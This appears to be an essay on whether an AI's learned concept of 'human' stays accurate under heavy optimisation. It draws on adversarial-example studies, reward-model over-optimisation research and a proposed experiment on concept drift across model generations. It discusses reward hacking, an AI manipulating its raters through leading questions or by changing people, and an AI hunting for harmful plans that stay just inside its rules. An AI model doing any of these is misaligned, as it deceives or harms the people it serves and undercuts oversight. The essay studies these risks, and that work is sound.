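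An AI that only sorts the beings it meets will rarely make a mistake. The risk is greater if it looks at a random sample of possible beings and creates the one with the highest score. If it looks at 1,000, it will choose a strange one about 1 per cent of the time. This rises to about 65 per cent if it looks at 100,000, and to 100 per cent if it looks at all one million. Its concept is equally accurate each time, so the increase comes only from searching more.

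The mistakes do so much damage because they are at the top of the ranking. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a score that is wrong by the same amount everywhere does no such damage, because it still ranks the options correctly.

### Images that only a network would call a cat

Researchers have known for more than a decade that slightly altered pictures, called *adversarial examples*, can make image classifiers fail. They have since trained classifiers to resist such changes, and recent work has examined whether this training also makes the classifiers' concepts more like ours.

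Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the full range of images that a network confidently classifies as a given object, such as a cat. They started with random noise and adjusted it until the network's confidence exceeded 90 per cent. With an ordinary network, the result still looked like noise to people. Each image consisted of 3,072 numbers, and they estimated that the images an ordinary network classified as the object varied in about 3,060 independent ways, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same kind of object. CLIP, a network trained on pictures and text, matched as wide a range of images to a string of random letters as to "a photo of a bedroom".

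Across 18 networks, those that better resisted adversarial changes accepted a narrower range of images. The figure fell to about 250 for the most resistant ones. Some of their images were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, but most were not. The comparison with photographs somewhat exaggerates the gap, because people also recognise drawings, toys and blurred pictures of cats, though nobody would accept the noise as a cat.

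In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images that two of four highly resistant classifiers confidently classified differently, for example as a lion and a race car. They used an image generator so that the images would not be mere noise. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices only 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice at least 85 per cent of the time.

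In the first result, the classifiers' average agreement with people had to be 50 per cent, because when two classifiers choose different labels, exactly one of them must match any given person. The result does show that none of the four was reliably closer to people than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other resistant classifiers that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

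Changing how a network processes images can also help. With the multi-resolution classifiers in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an attack that turns a cloud into a mountain adds a dark outline and reuses the white areas as snow, so people can see that the picture has become more like a mountain. More robust and more human-like vision models therefore reduce the problem, but the 2026 results show that a large gap remains. These studies used image classifiers much smaller than today's leading AI systems, which might do better.

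### Rewards that keep rising

Developers put similar pressure on language models when they train them against a *reward model*, a network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues used another model in place of human judges to score a language model's answers as this training moved it further from its starting point. The scores rose at first but fell beyond a certain point, because the training was now exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

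Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how the useful amount of optimisation depends on the amount of feedback. They found that the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to:

√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons between answers that the reward model learned from, and K measures how far training may move the language model from its starting point. If K is not the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41 per cent. Raising K much beyond log M brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. The formula fitted the experiments closely, although these too used a large model in place of people.

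A crude proxy can fail much more completely. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features of its answers. That reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

These results are worrying if an AI actually cares about its raters' approval rather than about people. They are weaker evidence about an AI that cares about people through a concept it learned from a vast amount of text, because that concept may be much more accurate than a reward model.

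### Better concepts, limits and consultation

Optimists can reply that better models will have fewer gaps for optimisation to exploit, as Salvatore and colleagues' more resistant networks did. In the example of the million beings, a better concept might misjudge one being instead of ten. An AI that looked at 100,000 of them would then choose a misjudged one 10 per cent of the time instead of 65 per cent. But a more capable AI would probably also look at more beings, and if it looked at all million, it would still choose the misjudged one. The danger therefore depends on whether concepts improve faster than search does, and the image studies do not settle whether the concept "human" would.

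Carlsmith argues that an AI need not optimise so hard for its concepts. It is easier to recognise cats than to produce the most cat-like image possible, and he thinks safe conduct mostly requires recognition. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action. If an AI's care for people worked like this, it might refuse to kill them or rebuild them without their consent. That refusal would block the outcome Ruthenis fears, in which an AI recombines the parts of humans it likes.

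The main objection, which Carlsmith himself describes, is that an AI with ambitious goals will search for plans that achieve them without breaking its rules, and may find one as bad as the plans the rules exclude. Such an AI searches for errors at the boundaries of "honest" and "harmless" even though it never tries to maximise either.

A rule must also carry enough weight to stop a plan the AI otherwise favours. The preference in the opening case has only a millionth or a billionth of the weight, so it could rule out harming people only where sparing them barely interfered with the AI's other goals. Carlsmith's argument is therefore more useful to developers who can deliberately train strong limits than to anyone relying on weak inherited care. He also notes that he has not seen a detailed argument that slightly wrong limits lead to disaster, like those made about slightly wrong long-term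 goals.

An AI could also ask living people about difficult cases instead of relying on its stored concept. This would work best for choices that people can understand, so it would not have helped Conitzer's ants. The AI might ask the wrong being, as it could with Ana's copy. If it wanted people's approval, it could try to get the answer it preferred by wording its questions carefully or changing the people.

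Training on human feedback already has a milder version of this problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback can slow over-optimisation, but that each round helps less. An AI that sincerely wanted to know what people thought would have less reason to manipulate them, but its training would have to produce that wish as well as concern for people.

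### How to measure drift in "human"

Researchers could test whether "human" changes as models improve by giving successive generations of one model family the same cases:

1. Write several thousand descriptions of beings, including ordinary people, things that are clearly not human, and disputed cases such as embryos, chimeras and digital copies. Ask a large and varied group of people how human each one is.
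2. For each generation, measure how human each being is according to the model's internal representations and its answers. Separately, record which beings it chooses to protect.
3. Search for new descriptions that one generation scores as clearly human and the next as clearly not human, and the reverse. Reznik and colleagues' search method needs only a model's scores, so researchers could adapt it for models whose internals are private.
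4. Ask people to judge these new cases without telling them how either generation scored them. Let them answer that they are unsure.
5. Have each generation search for the beings that it scores as most human, using the same amount of computation each time. Repeat this with more computation, and ask people about the results.

If "human" is a natural abstraction, people should side more often with the newer generation in step 4, and the beings in step 5 should become more recognisably human. A pessimist would expect later generations to keep agreeing with people about ordinary cases while their highest-scoring beings became stranger. On the middle view, the concept should stay stable only while the training data are still mostly human.

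Researchers could test the middle view by training a second series of models in which each generation learned more from text written by the one before. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* similarly suggested training one learner on another's outputs and checking whether both generalise in the same way.

The researchers would also need to train several copies of each generation from different random starting points to see how much their concepts vary by chance. Testing other concepts, such as "chair", would show whether "human" drifts more than they do. Small changes could add up. If each generation agreed with the previous one on 99 per cent of disputed cases, and the changes were independent and never reversed, the first and eleventh generations would agree on about 90 per cent. Recording the models' choices separately matters because emergent misalignment showed that a model's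 conduct can change quickly while its knowledge stays much the same.

These tests would not show how a concept changes when its holder gains new powers. For that, researchers could train a model only on text written before about 1950, describe a patient on a ventilator whose brain has permanently stopped working, and ask whether the patient is dead. People have never fully agreed about this, so there is no single correct answer. But if the model raised much the same considerations as doctors and families later did, that would be some evidence that an AI can extend a human concept to new situations as people would.
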